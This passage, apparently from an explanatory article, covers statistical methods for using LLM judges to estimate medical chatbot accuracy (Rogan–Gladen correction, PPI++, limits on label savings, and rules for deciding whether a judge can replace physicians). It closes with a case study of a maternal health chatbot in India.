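Suppose physicians pass 80% of 110 labelled answers. The judge passes 83% of the same answers and 85% of 10,000 others, which suggests that the labelled answers were slightly worse than the rest. With λ = 0.64, the estimated physician pass rate is 0.80 + 0.64 × 0.02, or about 81%.

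The original method sets λ to 1. PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate least uncertain, which is about 0.64 for the judge in the earlier example. If a judge's verdicts are nearly uninformative, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the physicians' labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction becomes very unstable with such a judge because it divides by a number close to zero.

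The next table compares the methods on the earlier example, in which 82% of answers are good. Each method uses physician labels for 110 randomly chosen answers, and the judge has also graded a very large number of other answers.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Physicians' labels alone | 75% to 89% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 72% to 92% |
| PPI++ | 76% to 88% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than using the physician labels alone. It uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and discards the direct evidence they provide about the system. PPI++ uses both kinds of information, but the gain is modest.

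This holds beyond the example. Lee and colleagues calculated when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise answer than the same number of labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it has to be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to help. If 82% of a system's answers are good, the judge has to be right nearly 90% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two chatbot replies is better, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

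The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the labelled set contains a different share of bad answers from the full set, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where prediction-powered inference was biased. A hospital that reuses an old set of labels for a new batch of answers may therefore do better with the Rogan–Gladen correction. If it can label a fresh random sample of each system's answers, PPI++ is usually the better choice.

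PPI++ can't make up for a very poor judge either. In Fiedler's biology test, it ranked the two models correctly but estimated Gemma 3's lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8.

### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

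A simple case shows where the half comes from. With PPI++ and plenty of unlabelled answers, the share of labels saved is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the physicians'. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and 900 of the judge's 1,000 verdicts are also right. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 bad answers and wrongly rejects 100 good ones. Half of the answers it rejects are then good, the squared correlation is 0.44, and the judge saves 44% of the labels. The saving approaches 50% as the model and the judge both become more accurate. If the judge instead misses 50 bad answers and rejects 50 good ones, it saves only about 20%.

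The limit matters most for new models that are at least as good as any available judge. It matters less when physicians have written reference answers, because a judge can then be much more accurate than the model it grades. But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a large saving in labels. The judge in the earlier example is right about 89% of the time and the system it grades about 82%, yet the judge saves only about 35% of the labels.

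The theorem also covers only the number of physician labels needed to estimate a system's average accuracy, not other uses of a judge, such as choosing which answers physicians should read first.

### Deciding whether a judge can replace a physician

The alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues compares a model with each physician in turn to see which is closer to the other physicians. The result depends heavily on the margin allowed for the model's lower cost. They recommend a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts.

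Suppose the physician is closer to the others on 15 of 100 answers, the model is closer on 10, and they tie on 75. The physician's lead of 5 percentage points is significantly smaller than the 20-point margin (p ≈ 0.002), so the model wins the comparison. Without the margin, it would lose. A 20-point margin may be reasonable for judging tone, but it seems much too generous for judging whether a dose is safe. Researchers could use a smaller margin for dangerous answers, but they would need more labels. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, halving the margin to 10 points typically doubled the number of items needed, to between 100 and 150.

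They also found that a model can pass on one criterion and fail on another. In one dataset, six trained annotators scored features of skin lesions that help identify melanoma. All the models tested on the images passed on colour, but they did poorly on shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical or had an irregular border. Overall, Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six annotators and GPT-4o won against none, although their correlations with the annotators were fairly close (0.73 and 0.67).

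In this test, uncertainty counts against the model because the model has to show that it is good enough. Under the acceptance rule in *An evidence-traceable benchmark*, uncertainty can help the judge. A judge passes if it reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores or if its 95% interval includes their mean, and a wide interval is more likely to include it.

Overall, the benchmark's judge passed without this help. Its macro-F1 of 0.930 was above the physicians' mean of 0.904, which met the first condition. It would have failed the second because its interval (0.915 to 0.945) lay entirely above that mean.

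On critical errors, such as misusing a clinical threshold, the judge scored 0.906 and the physicians averaged 0.930. The researchers didn't apply their rule to individual criteria, but the judge would have passed on this one because its wide interval, from 0.825 to 0.970, included the physicians' mean. An interval as narrow as the overall one would have run from about 0.89 to 0.92 and excluded that mean, so the judge could have passed only by reaching the lower quartile. More labels could therefore have turned a pass into a fail without changing the judge's score.

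A better rule is to set a margin in advance and require the whole interval for the difference between judge and physicians to lie above it. Grolleau and colleagues did this for their jury at Stanford, with a margin of 0.10 in kappa. Under this rule, more labels make a good judge more likely to pass and a bad one less likely.

### Dividing the work between judges and clinicians

Judges can be useful during development even if they aren't good enough to approve a system. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) evaluated a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy in India. They used Gemini Pro to compare four versions of the system on 781 real questions, and had three maternal health experts assess a much smaller set of answers for safety.

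The experts first helped improve the judge. An early version agreed with them only 68.3% of the time, partly because it penalized the chatbot for answering that it didn't know and marked Indian guidelines as wrong. Jha and colleagues then gave the judge the guideline excerpts that the chatbot had retrieved and told it to check claims against those excerpts instead of its own knowledge. They report that this substantially improved its alignment with the experts.

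The final judge still agreed with the experts on correctness less (weighted kappa 0.31) than the experts agreed with one another (0.45). Jha and colleagues therefore used its scores mainly to compare versions. Adding a triage step to the version that retrieved guidelines improved the average correctness score from 1.57 to 1.39, on a scale from 1 (best) to 3. The triage step responds to possible emergencies with messages written by experts.

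This comparison relies on raw judge scores, so it could be wrong if the judge's errors differed between versions. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The final system used prewritten messages for only 17 of the 781 questions. If the version in the comparison did the same, those messages could have improved the average by at most 0.04, even if all 17 answers had gone from the worst score to the best.

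Jha and colleagues tested emergencies with 150 patient profiles written by their partners instead of relying on the real questions. Of the 150 profiles, 90 needed urgent care, and the system escalated 78 of those. It missed 2 of the 45 immediate emergencies and 10 of the 45 cases that needed care the same day. Only 4 of the real questions triggered an emergency message in the final system, and a random sample of them would have contained too few emergencies to measure how often the system misses one.

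The experts found no serious safety problems in 59 ordinary answers, but the 95% interval for their rate extends to 6.1%. If each of the platform's 1,500 to 3,000 new users a month asked one question, a 6.1% rate would mean roughly 90 to 180 seriously unsafe answers a month. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the experts would have to read about 380 answers without finding a serious problem.
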